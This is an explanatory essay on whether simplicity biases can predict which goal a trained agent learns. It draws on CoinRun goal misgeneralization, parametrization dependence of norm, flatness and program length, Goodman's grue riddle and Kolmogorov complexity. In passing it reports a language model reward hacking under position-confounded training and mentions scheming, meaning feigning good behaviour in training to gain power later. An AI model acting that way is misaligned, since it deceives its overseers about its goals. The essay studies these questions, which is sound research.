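# Why simplicity biases depend on parametrization and what that means for predicting learned goals

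## Why training leaves a system's goal undecided

A simplicity bias is a machine-learning system's tendency to settle on simple solutions when several solutions fit its training data equally well. AI safety researchers use these biases to try to forecast what a trained system will pursue in situations its training did not cover. Their forecasts need a measure of simplicity, but under the common measures, a solution's score can change when the same solution is written in different terms.

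A well-known example of a goal that training leaves open comes from the video game CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game as a test for reinforcement learning, in which an agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn a numerical reward. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall.

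At least two goals fit this training. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same set-up, defines them as two reward functions. R gives a reward of 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and R′ gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches the right side of the level. On the training levels, an agent that scores well on one also scores well on the other. Running towards tall walls would fit the training too. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level.

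Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask how an agent will behave in environments unlike those it trained in, given its training history and knowledge of how it or similar agents behave in training. One common answer is that the agent will follow the simplest goal that fits its training. Whether this answer predicts anything depends on what "simplest" means and whether a forecaster can settle that meaning before seeing the result.

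### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues call the reward in training the "intended objective" and the reward that the agent appears to optimize in the new environment the "behavioral objective". Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. An agent that gets stuck in a corner because somebody flipped its view upside down doesn't meet this condition. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that a better model of the world usually repairs incompetence but can make the outcome worse if the system plans towards the wrong goal.

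Training can leave a system's goal undecided even when the reward is correct. The CoinRun designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. The same problem can arise in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the training reward was correct but confounded with the position of the answer in a multiple-choice list.

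A system's goal, as the term is used here, is whatever its behaviour in new situations is best described as pursuing. Shah and colleagues similarly count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, even if the system has no inner representation of the goal and no desire for it. Langosco and colleagues make this idea a statistical test by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were maximizing a reward with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule with no aim. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* instead defines goals as internally represented, which is a stronger claim and harder to check. The behavioural definition still depends on how the observer chooses to describe the goals, because inferring a goal from a path with Langosco and colleagues' method requires a prior, meaning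 probabilities given to the candidate goals before any path is seen. This choice hardly matters when the candidates are the coin and the right-hand end, since a few levels with the coin elsewhere will show which goal fits, provided the prior gave both a reasonable probability.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define exactly how training can leave a goal undecided in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals, U and Ũ, if the same policies are optimal for both under every condition included in training. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some other condition, every policy that is best for Ũ performs very badly according to U. They prove that if a training method may output *any* agent that is capable in training, it may output one that pursues Ũ elsewhere.

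Training can leave the goal undecided even when some levels distinguish the candidate goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) considers training in which a small share of levels distinguishes them. If scores run from 0 to 1 and that share is no larger than the shortfall from the best possible score that training tolerates, some policy that follows the wrong goal on every level still counts as good enough. For example, if the coin lies somewhere unusual in one level out of a hundred and training tolerates a shortfall of 0.01, the reward alone cannot rule out the agent that always runs right.

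These theorems establish only what *may* happen, because the lemma of Friedl and colleagues concerns a method that could return any of the capable agents, whereas real training methods are more likely to return some than others.

### Inductive bias and three measures of simplicity

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and its parameters, or weights, are the many adjustable numbers that determine which function it computes. The parametrization is the mapping from these numbers to functions. A reparametrization changes that mapping but keeps the same set of available functions. Shah and colleagues describe misgeneralization in terms of two settings of the weights that can perform equally well on the training data but behave differently on other inputs.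 Which setting training produces depends on inductive biases and on chance, such as the random initial weights.

Some biases come from an explicit penalty that the engineer adds. Others come from the path training takes through the space of weights, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) reserves the term implicit bias for these. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a stand-in goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, either because it is rewarded more often or because it relies on features that are "simpler or more favored by the inductive biases of the model". The "or" in that phrase matters because the forecast is circular if "simple" only means "favoured". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (scheming means pretending to behave well in training in order to gain power later), calls that usage "trivial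 simplicity" and sets it aside. A useful measure of simplicity has to be independent of the outcome it predicts, and three candidates dominate the discussion.

The first candidate is the norm, the size of the weight vector. Engineers commonly train with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update and so directly favors small-norm solutions. But different norms can rank the same solutions differently. The pair of weights (1, 1) is smaller than (0, 1.8) under the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) but larger under the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values).

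A network's loss measures how badly it fits its training data. A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises fast. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) lists several definitions of flatness: the volume of the surrounding region in which the loss stays nearly constant, the curvature at the minimum, and the highest loss within a small distance of it. Flatness is appealing because a network at a flat minimum tolerates imprecise weights, so it can be written down with fewer digits.

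Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed code. Carlsmith describes a version used by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, which measures how long a program would have to be to express the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. The theoretical counterpart is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a chosen universal machine, a computer that can run any program.

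The measures are related for at least one class of networks, those that apply the same layers in a loop and store weights at a fixed precision. For these networks, Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function grows as K/log K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem holds in the limit of very complex functions, and it concerns the smallest weights that exist, which training may not find.

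### Four operations under one name

"It depends on the parametrization" can refer to any of four operations, and arguments about simplicity often slide between them.

(a) An analyst can re-describe a fixed, trained network in other coordinates by using an invertible rule to convert its weights θ into new numbers ψ. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) gives the example of weight normalization, which expresses a weight vector as a length and a direction. The network's loss stays the same, but the curvature of the loss can change, because curvature measures how the loss bends per unit of a coordinate, and the units have changed.

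(b) *Moving to other weights that compute the same function.* The weights change but the coordinates stay the same. Dinh and colleagues use networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights into a layer of these units and halving all the weights out of it leaves every output the same, but changes the sharpness of the minimum and, in general, the norm. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish this rescaling symmetry, which relates two points in one space of weights, from re-description, which relates two spaces.

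(c) *Changing the coordinates in which training runs* can change which solution it finds. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose an engineer replaces one weight θ with ψ = 10θ and lets gradient descent adjust ψ. The loss changes a tenth as fast per unit of ψ, so the step in ψ is a tenth of the old step in θ. Converting it back into θ shrinks it by another factor of ten. That weight now learns a hundred times more slowly, while the other weights learn at the same rate as before. If the network can fit the data in several ways, it may end up using the other weights to do so. Kristiadi and colleagues trace this effect to the metric, the rule for measuring the length of a step in a given direction. If the engineer converts the metric along with the weights, training follows the same path as before,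 at least for very small steps, but ordinary gradient descent omits this conversion. *Linear programming using diagonal linear networks* (2023) describes how, in linear models, gradient descent on the original weights typically finds the solution with the smallest L2 norm, while gradient descent on a quadratic reparametrization, started close to zero, typically finds a sparse solution, with most weights at or near zero.

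Changing how the inputs are represented can change what a system learns, even when the training data carry the same information. For example, a simple linear learner multiplies each of two features by a weight and adds the results. In training, both features always equal 1 and the right output is 1, so any two weights that sum to 1 will fit. Gradient descent from zero finds the pair with the smallest L2 norm, which is 0.5 and 0.5. If the first feature is instead recorded in units a third as large, it reads 3 rather than 1, and gradient descent finds 0.3 and 0.1. Given an object with only the first feature, the original learner outputs 0.5 and the new one outputs 0.9. In a linear learner, this change is equivalent to training with different coordinates for the weights. Replacing the pixels of a game screen with a list of objects and positions generally has no such equivalent.

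Operations (a) and (b) don't change the network's current behaviour on any input, whether in training or outside it. A score that changes under either of them therefore cannot, on its own, distinguish an agent that seeks coins from one that runs right. Rescaled weights do have different gradients, however, so further training from them may produce a different result. Operations (c) and (d) can change what the system learns initially. Dinh and colleagues also discuss re-encoding a trained network's inputs and undoing the encoding inside the network. Like (a) and (b), this leaves behaviour unchanged, and it alters only the network's apparent sensitivity to its input.

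### Two opposed reactions

One objection to forecasts based on simplicity is that they are empty because simplicity is relative. Supporters of this objection can cite problems with all three measures. Dinh and colleagues conclude that the link between the geometry of the loss and a function's behaviour is "meaningless" unless one specifies the parametrization. For description length, Musat says the theory's main limitation is its dependence on a programming language, since someone could choose the language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data. The textbook reply is that switching languages adds at most a constant to any program's length, but Carlsmith writes that he is unsure when such constants matter to a given analysis. The CoinRun agent shows how simplicity could be used to explain either outcome after the fact. Now that we know the agent went right, "go right" sounds simpler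 than "find the coin and go to it". Had it chased coins, a commentator could have said that one object is simpler than a layout of walls and edges, and a language with a short word for "coin" would have supported the claim.

One could instead argue that a real training run fixes its own coordinates, so it does no harm that simplicity is relative to parametrization. Engineers choose an architecture, an input format and an optimizer, and the reparametrizations they didn't use have no influence on the result. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) makes this argument about flatness, objecting that Dinh and colleagues compared two versions of a model in one arbitrary space when each belongs in its own. Carlsmith, who does not assume that simplicity is objective, often works with "parameter simplicity", roughly the number of parameters a network uses for an algorithm, because training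 has to use parameters sparingly. Langosco and colleagues also found the same misplaced goals across several random starting points, which would be odd if nothing systematic favoured them.

A sceptic of simplicity arguments can grant that the run has definite coordinates and still ask which quantity, measured in those coordinates, training keeps small. Carlsmith leaves open how exactly one would measure parameter simplicity. A measure that ignores coordinates does not settle the matter either. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) offers one, a version of sharpness based on the Fisher metric, which judges a step in the weights by how much it alters the model's output probabilities. However, Kristiadi and colleagues show that any metric gives consistent answers if the analyst converts it properly between coordinates, so a forecaster cannot use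 consistency to choose a metric. A defender of simplicity arguments can reply that experiments could fill this gap in knowledge about training, and that a quantity can depend on coordinates and still predict behaviour once those coordinates are known. The sceptic will want to see the measure and the predicted goal written down before the run.

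## How the grue puzzle makes simplicity depend on vocabulary

Philosophers have long argued that the simplicity of a hypothesis depends on the language used to state it. Nelson Goodman gave the argument its standard form in the 1940s and 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the puzzle shows that induction, or inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones, requires a distinction between "projectible" predicates, which carry over to new cases, and predicates that don't. It is difficult to find a basis for that distinction.

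### Grue, bleen and their mirror image

Suppose every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and pick a date t in the future. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, sets out Goodman's two new predicates, which amount to this:

- *Grue* applies to a thing that somebody examines before t if the thing is green, and to any other thing if it is blue.
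- *Bleen* applies to a thing that somebody examines before t if the thing is blue, and to any other thing if it is green.

An object can be grue without changing colour at t. A stone that miners first dig up after t is grue if it is blue, even if it has been blue for a million years.

The emeralds that people have examined so far are therefore all grue as well as green. Under the simplest rule of induction, finding that some As are B confirms that all As are B. If B can be any predicate, the same emeralds confirm "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the two hypotheses contradict each other about every emerald that nobody examines before t.

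Most people's first reaction is that grue is a trick word, because its definition mentions a date and glues two colours together. Goodman's reply was that someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define the English words like this:

- *Green* applies to a thing that somebody examines before t if the thing is grue, and to any other thing if it is bleen.
- *Blue* applies to a thing that somebody examines before t if the thing is bleen, and to any other thing if it is grue.

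These are the same sentences with the colour words swapped, so for a grue speaker the definition of "green" mentions a date. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) distinguishes two versions of the objection to predicates that involve dates. Banning words that themselves refer to a time doesn't rule out "grue", which is a single word, and banning words that can be analysed into terms referring to a time rules out every predicate, including "green".

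Appeals to sameness also depend on vocabulary. In English, a grue emerald from before t and one from after t are different colours, but Norton explains that a grue speaker can define a counterpart of "same" under which they match. For every formal merit green has in English, grue has a corresponding one in the grue speaker's vocabulary.

### A grue-like goal for the CoinRun agent

The construction works for goals too. In the CoinRun levels that Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. Call that "the wall" for short, and splice the two names as Goodman spliced his colours:

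- The *coll* is the coin if the coin and the wall touch, and otherwise it is the wall.
- The *wain* is the wall if the coin and the wall touch, and otherwise it is the coin.

The coll is the coin if the coin and the wall touch, and the wall otherwise. The wain is the other of the two. An agent whose goal is to reach the coll does what the designers wanted on every training level, where the coin touches the wall. But if the coin is in the middle of a level, the agent runs past it to the wall. The coin can also be defined in terms of the coll and the wain. These are always the coin and the wall in some order, so they touch exactly when the coin and the wall touch. The coin is therefore the coll if the coll and the wain touch, and the wain otherwise.

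| Goal | In the coin-and-wall vocabulary | In the coll-and-wain vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Reach the coin (3 words) | Reach the coll if coll and wain touch, otherwise reach the wain (12 words) |
| Grue-like | Reach the coin if coin and wall touch, otherwise reach the wall (12 words) | Reach the coll (3 words) |

Given the same training levels, a forecaster who expects the agent to learn the goal with the shortest description will predict coin-seeking in one vocabulary and coll-seeking in the other.

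Translating a goal into another vocabulary doesn't change what an agent does. An agent that pursues coins will do so whether an analyst describes its goal in three words or twelve, just as a trained network computes the same outputs after someone converts its weights to new coordinates. But vocabulary can affect behavior if an engineer builds it into the agent's input. Suppose an agent is designed to head for the first of two positions that a program gives it. One program lists the coin's position first, and another lists the coll's position first. Both programs send the same numbers during training, but on new levels the agent will chase coins with the first program and run to the wall with the second.

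The coll goal is also less exotic than its definition suggests. It roughly matches what Langosco and colleagues saw their agents do, which was to run past a stray coin to the right-hand end, and English has a short phrase for that, "go to the end". A goal can look gerrymandered even when a very similar goal has an everyday name, so counting English words can't settle which of them a network would learn.

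### Entrenchment and natural properties

Goodman accepted that form alone cannot separate "green" from "grue", so he looked at how people had used the words. A predicate is *entrenched* to the extent that people have used it, or another predicate true of the same things, to extend past findings to new cases. People have done this many times with "green" but hardly ever with "grue". When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman's rule is to drop the one with the poorly entrenched predicate.

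Entrenchment is hard to fault as a description of what people do, and anyone can apply it before the new observations arrive. It immediately rules out "coll". But it gives no reason to expect a game-playing network to favor the same terms, since the network starts from random weights and pixels, with no record of which words people have projected. The case is less clear for a language model, because its training text does contain such a record. Entrenchment also gives no basis for choosing between the two goals that CoinRun left open, because "coin" and "right-hand end" are both old, well-used expressions.

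In Norton's summary, the philosopher W. V. Quine's answer is that "green" is a natural kind term in our wider science and "grue" isn't, so induction is safe if it keeps to natural kinds. This requires an account of what makes a kind natural. In the 1980s, David Lewis took some properties to be perfectly natural as a matter of objective fact, and graded the rest by how long a definition they need in terms of those. That would give simplicity a fixed language, so it would no longer depend on the speaker's vocabulary. However, Lewis's examples of perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, come from fundamental physics. A coin in a video game is a pattern on a screen, and nobody could write out definitions of the coin and the wall in terms of charge and compare their lengths.

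Speaks mentions a more modest version, on which the trouble with grue is that whether a stone is grue depends on whether somebody has looked at it, while whether it is green does not. This objection applies to the emeralds but not to the coll, which depends only on the layout of a level.

One can also express the preference for green over grue as a prior. Suppose someone initially considers "all emeralds are green" 99 times as probable as "all emeralds are grue". Both hypotheses make every green emerald found before t equally probable, so the odds are still 99 to 1 after a thousand emeralds. Norton grants that this keeps the grue hypothesis improbable, but adds that a Bayesian must still defend applying a calculus for games of chance to every kind of uncertainty. The more pressing problem for a forecaster is that the 99 is arbitrary. In machine learning, the odds would have to come from knowledge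 of what the training method favours.

Entrenchment, natural kinds and priors all rely on a preference among predicates that doesn't come from the evidence. This may be unavoidable, because a technical result in *Not Enough There There* generalizes the grue problem to any process for detecting which hypothesis a body of evidence favours.

### Where the symmetry breaks down

People knew that patterns can continue in more than one way long before Goodman. Norton finds the point in David Hume in the eighteenth century and W. Stanley Jevons in the nineteenth. Goodman's new claim was that *no* account of induction could choose between the continuations, because the definitions of green and grue mirror each other perfectly. Norton accepts that the definitions are symmetrical but argues that the surrounding facts break the symmetry. Gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including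 colour, but their grue-like properties aren't constant in this way. An account of induction that can use this fact has a reason to prefer green.

A grue speaker can translate that fact too, then the chemistry behind it, and so on until all of science has a grue version. Norton thinks this is self-defeating, because once the translation covers every instrument and every law, the two descriptions no longer differ on any statable fact. The sensible conclusion is then that they describe the same world in two notations, just as 1 inch and 2.54 centimetres describe the same length.

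Norton knows of no simple way to carry the green–grue swap through all of physics, so he illustrates the point with a related transformation. At time t, every length and duration doubles and every mass halves, while the speed of light and Planck's constant keep their numerical values. Gravity would reveal the change, so Norton sets it aside. Under the old description, an emerald reflects green light at 550 terahertz both before and after t. Under the new one, it reflects infrared light at 275 terahertz after t, but all clocks, prisms and colour charts have changed correspondingly. The emeralds seen before t confirm both descriptions equally, which is harmless because both predict the same observations in every experiment.

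The other way to get perfect symmetry is to remove facts from the world. Norton imagines emeralds in the shape of left hands, right hands or spheres. All the emeralds found so far are right-handed, so they are also "reft-handed", meaning right-handed if examined before t and otherwise left-handed. A glove could normally distinguish the two properties, since one glove fits every right-handed emerald but not every reft-handed one. Norton removes that test by putting each emerald in a separate space from which nothing can travel to another, so "the same handedness" has no meaning across spaces. "All emeralds are right-handed" and "all emeralds are reft-handed" then both mean only that no emerald is a sphere.

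The reply convincingly answers the claim that no account of induction could ever choose between "green" and "grue". Goodman's construction defeats only the unrestricted rule "some As are B, so all As are B", which considers only the form of the sentences. Similarly, re-describing a training run in new parameters, and converting the metric to match, gives two notations for the same run.

Ordinary facts also separate the coin from the coll. A coin looks the same wherever it lies, so a network that takes the screen as input can find it by detecting a single pattern. To find the coll, the network has to find both the coin and the wall and check whether they touch. A forecaster can know this from the input format before training starts. To choose between the coin and the right-hand end, the forecaster also needs to know how readily this sort of network learns shapes compared with positions. Norton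 holds that induction has no universal rules and that only local facts justify particular inferences. On that view, the forecaster has to get the missing facts by studying networks.

### Counting adjustable parameters

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober drew attention to the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), a statistical rule that seemed to make simplicity a matter of arithmetic. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike had devised it in the 1970s. *Simplicity in Model Selection* (Norton 2012) explains how it works. A model here is a family of hypotheses, such as all the straight lines y = A + Bx, and each choice of A and B picks out one line. The likelihood L of a line is the probability it gives to the data. Comparing families by the likelihood of their best member unfairly favors flexible families, because they can fit random noise. For example, if a bus comes at 11:58,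 12:04 and 12:02 on three days, the hypothesis that its arrivals cycle through exactly those times fits perfectly but isn't credible.

Akaike asked how well a family's best member would do on average over all the data sets that the same source might produce. The answer is that fitting to noise inflates log L by about d, the dimension of the family's parameter space. The corrected score is

log L − d.

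Straight lines have d = 2 and fifth-degree polynomials have d = 6, so the polynomial is preferred only if it raises log L by more than 4. Akaike derived this penalty from assumptions about the case, chiefly that the true source lies in the family and that the sample is large. Norton stresses that the penalty doesn't come from a principle that nature is simple.

Scott DeVito objected in 1997 that the number of adjustable parameters is a matter of convention. He argued that the grue hypothesis has an extra parameter, the date t, when stated in English, but that the green hypothesis has the extra parameter when stated in the grue language. AIC, which penalizes adjustable parameters, would then favour green for an English speaker and grue for a speaker of the grue language.

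Forster answered in 1999 that DeVito had miscounted the adjustable parameters. A parameter is adjustable only if changing it picks out a different member of the family. Goodman's t is a fixed date, so each hypothesis is a family with one member and has no adjustable parameters in either language. Letting the date vary doesn't help, because every future date fits today's emeralds equally well, so there is no best estimate and no fitting to noise for the penalty to correct. AIC therefore favors neither green nor grue, and Forster conceded that it doesn't solve Goodman's riddle. He also argued that "the number of adjustable parameters" is an imprecise name for a quantity in Akaike's theorem that concerns how the parameters affect expected fit, and that renaming things doesn't change this quantity.

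Suppose we measure y only at x = −1, 0 and 1, and get values close to −1, 0 and 1. We could fit these values with the family of lines y = bx or the family of curves y = bx³. Since −1, 0 and 1 are their own cubes, the two families agree at every measured point, whatever b is. They can differ at other points. With b = 1, for example, the line gives 2 at x = 2 and the curve gives 8.

Suppose a second analyst records u = x³ instead of x. The table of data stays the same, but the old curves become the straight lines y = bu, and the old lines become the curves y = b∛u. Each family has dimension one in both notations, so AIC ranks them equally in both. But a preference for straight lines leads the first analyst to predict 2 and the second to predict 8.

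Dimension also doesn't depend on how many symbols the parameters are written with. Writing b as b₁ + b₂ adds a symbol, but only the sum moves the line, so the dimension is still one. Interleaving the decimal digits of two parameters, A and B, packs them into a single number, but a small step in that number, from 0.0999 to 0.1000, takes B from 0.99 to 0.00. Akaike's derivation only applies when small changes in a parameter have small effects, so it doesn't cover this packing.

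DeVito's worry also applies to choosing which families of curves to compare. An analyst who works in x will usually try straight lines first, then quadratics, then cubics. On this list, y = x³ first appears among the cubics, a family of dimension four. For an analyst who works in u, the same curve is a straight line, in a family of dimension two, and y = x isn't a polynomial at all. Once there are measurements at enough values of x to determine all four coefficients of a cubic, the first analyst's penalty for y = x³ is twice the second's. In the extreme case, someone looks at the data, finds a curve that fits perfectly, and lists it as a family of one with no penalty. The usual remedy is to choose the list on independent grounds before looking at the data. Someone forecasting a learned goal would likewise have to write down both the candidate goals and the measure for ranking them before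 the run.

Forster was right that the dimension of a given family doesn't depend on language, but language can still affect which curve counts as simple, as DeVito said. *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* lists language invariance among the properties of minimum message length, a rival criterion that favours the hypothesis allowing the shortest coded message about the data. But this criterion has a similar limit, because the code depends on a prior that somebody has to choose.

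### The no-free-lunch theorems

Machine learning has its own version of the puzzle in the no-free-lunch theorems. One such theorem states that, averaged over every possible target, no learning method does better than guessing on cases outside its training data. Researchers often present these theorems as a formal version of Hume's problem, that past regularities don't guarantee anything about the future. David Wolpert, who proved the first of them, has also made this connection. *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* (Lauc, 2018) argues that they restate Goodman's problem instead.

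He proves this by pairing every concept C that a learner gets right on unseen cases with a concept C′ that agrees with C on all the training data and disagrees with it everywhere else. Any accuracy the learner gains on unseen cases of C, it loses on C′, so its average accuracy on unseen cases is at chance.

CoinRun provides a small example. Suppose we describe each place in a level by two yes-or-no attributes, whether it has a coin and whether it is the right-hand end. In training, a place with both attributes is the target and a place with neither isn't. The learner never sees a coin elsewhere or a right-hand end without a coin. Four concepts fit the training data: "coin", "right-hand end", "either" and "both". A learner that guesses "coin" classifies both unseen kinds of place correctly if the target is "coin", neither if it is "right-hand end", and one if it is "either" or "both". Averaged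 over the four possible targets, it gets half of the unseen kinds right, as would a learner that made any other guess. Here the C′ for "coin" is "right-hand end", so the grue-like partner of an ordinary concept can also be ordinary.

Lauc contrasts the theorem with Hume's problem, saying it implies that we can learn everything from data, which was Goodman's complaint, rather than nothing. He also restates Goodman's riddle in the theorem's form, as the claim that any inductive strategy's success, averaged over all possible languages, is 0.5. The comparison holds up well because C and C′ are each the other with its answers reversed on unseen cases, so each can be defined from the other, just as green and grue can. By counting all concepts equally, the theorem removes any fact that could favour one of the pair, and so builds in the complete symmetry that Norton says ordinary circumstances lack.

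For the same reason, we can learn little from the theorem about a particular training run. Lauc notes that the result holds for a restricted set of concepts only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the labels among the inputs always yields another concept in the set, and that very few sets meet this condition. If designers rewarded only kinds of object, never places, a learner that guessed "coin" would beat chance. The theorem proves that learning requires some bias, but it doesn't establish which bias a network has or whether that bias suits the task.

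### Tying simplicity to measurement

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, tries to exclude grue languages altogether. He begins with the most extreme case, in which any theory, however complicated, is written as Ξ = 0 by inventing a symbol Ξ that combines all its laws. Every theory then has one short law, so a definition of simplicity that allows this is useless.

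Scorzato's remedy starts from what people can measure. He postulates that a single direct measurement gives a central value and a margin of error without gaps. (Technically, the region of error is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) A thermometer, for example, never gives a reading of "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 degrees". Suppose somebody examines a newly found green emerald very close to t, using a slightly uncertain clock. The wavelength and the time each have an ordinary margin of error, but translated into the other vocabulary, the result is "grue or bleen", with a gap between the two. Grue therefore has to be worked out from a colour and a time, and a theory in terms of grue needs an extra step to connect it with observation. The problem is worse long after t, because nobody can tell whether an old green emerald is grue unless someone recorded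 when it was first examined.

On this basis, Scorzato defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest equivalent formulation in any language. An equivalent formulation must preserve the theory's logic and leave the same quantities measurable with the same precision. In general, Ξ = 0 fails the second condition. Scorzato illustrates this with the joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. Its supporters have to assume that people rarely lie, except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld. They could shorten this by calling everyone else "Ξ-people" and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use the new word throughout history and science without losing accuracy, they would need to know whether each person in every study had ever claimed to live in Bielefeld.

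This breaks the tie between green and grue by using a fact about instruments that no renaming can remove. Scorzato supports the wider definition with worked cases from several sciences and a challenge to find counterexamples. He aims to describe which theories scientists agree to rule out, and he explicitly declines to argue that simpler theories are more likely to hold in future. A forecast of what a network will do on new levels is a claim of that second kind.

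Scorzato also goes further than Forster on AIC, holding that such criteria are defined only within a given parametrization. That seems too strong for the dimension of a single family, but it fits the problem of choosing the list. His own measure depends on what is measurable, which he thinks the nature of the problem determines. For a trained agent, the engineer largely determines what is measurable by choosing the input. An agent that sees the screen has to work out where the coll is from the coin and the wall, while an agent that receives the coll's position as a number has to work out where the coin is.

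## How program length depends on the reference machine

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring complexity by the length of computer programs. A machine can execute a program whatever language its author speaks, but Kolmogorov saw that the grue puzzle still arises in the choice of programming language. His answer, which Sterkenburg (2018) quotes in *Universal Prediction*, was that the theory of algorithms makes it possible to define complexity "in an almost invariant way". Changing the programming language can still change the measured complexity by up to a constant number of bits. That constant is negligible next to a very long description, but it can exceed the length of a simple goal's entire description.

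### From program length to a prior

On a universal machine U, whose programs are strings of bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of its shortest program p:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares two strings of a thousand digits. One is all 9s, which a one-line loop can print. The other is random, so even the shortest program that prints it has to contain nearly all of its digits. Hypotheses also have a complexity, because a program can compute what a hypothesis predicts. Goals do too, if someone writes them as reward functions, like R and R′ in CoinRun.

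Solomonoff turned program lengths into probabilities. Suppose someone types a program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. A particular program of length L then comes up with probability 2 to the power −L. As long as no complete program is the beginning of another one, these probabilities add up to at most 1, so they can serve as a prior. The *universal prior* gives a hypothesis h the weight

w(h) = 2^(−K(h))

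Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. Rathmanner and Hutter see this weighting as reconciling two old maxims. It follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations, because every computable hypothesis gets some weight, and William of Occam's advice to prefer the simplest, because hypotheses with shorter programs get more.

*Minimum description length* (MDL) applies a similar idea to a body of data. In its two-part form, the cost of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known:

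L(h) + L(data | h)

For example, take a thousand game levels and two rules for where the reward is. The first rule takes 50 bits to state and is right on every level, so it needs no list of exceptions. The second takes only 30 bits but is wrong on five levels. There are about eight trillion ways to pick five levels out of a thousand, so listing the exceptions takes about 43 bits. The second rule therefore needs at least 73 bits in total, which makes the first rule the shorter description overall.

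If two rules are both right on every training level, the second part is the same for both, so the comparison depends only on L(h), which varies with the language. Statisticians who use MDL in practice mostly avoid universal machines. Sterkenburg explains that they design codes for particular families of models and measure the complexity of a family rather than of a single hypothesis, so his criticisms of Solomonoff's theory don't apply to their work.

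### The invariance theorem

Let V be a second universal machine, and write K′ for complexity measured on V. Because U is universal, some fixed string t makes it imitate V, so that U(tp) = V(p) for every program p. Solomonoff described this string as "translation instructions", in a passage that Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, reproduce. A programmer would call it an interpreter. The proof takes three steps:

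1. Let p be the shortest program for x on V. Its length is K′(x).
2. The string tp makes U output x, and its length is length(t) + K′(x).
3. The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that, so K(x) ≤ K′(x) + length(t).

Swapping the machines gives K′(x) ≤ K(x) + length(t′), where t′ is an interpreter that runs U's programs on V. If c is the length of the longer interpreter, then for every x

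|K(x) − K′(x)| ≤ c

The constant c doesn't depend on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where a single constant bounds the difference in shortest program length for every string. The constant may be large, but it becomes irrelevant for long enough strings.

The proof requires machines that can run each other's programs unchanged after a fixed prefix. The lecture notes mention a machine without this property, which can carry out any computation but reads programs only as strings of 1s. These strings grow much faster than the programs they encode, so no constant bounds the difference in length.

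### What a gap of twenty bits is worth

Suppose goal A takes 100 bits on U and goal B takes 120. The universal prior then gives A 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight of B. On V, A could be up to c bits longer than on U and B up to c bits shorter, so B is only guaranteed to be at least 20 − 2c bits longer than A. If c is 10 or more, that bound is zero or negative, and A may no longer be shorter. The theorem guarantees that two goals keep their order only when the gap between them is larger than 2c.

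Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable languages would differ "by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands". He concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. This is plausible for a novel whose shortest description presumably runs to millions of bits. But if c is 300, the theorem guarantees the same ordering on both machines only for gaps of more than 600 bits. It would allow A to take 400 bits on V while B takes only a few.

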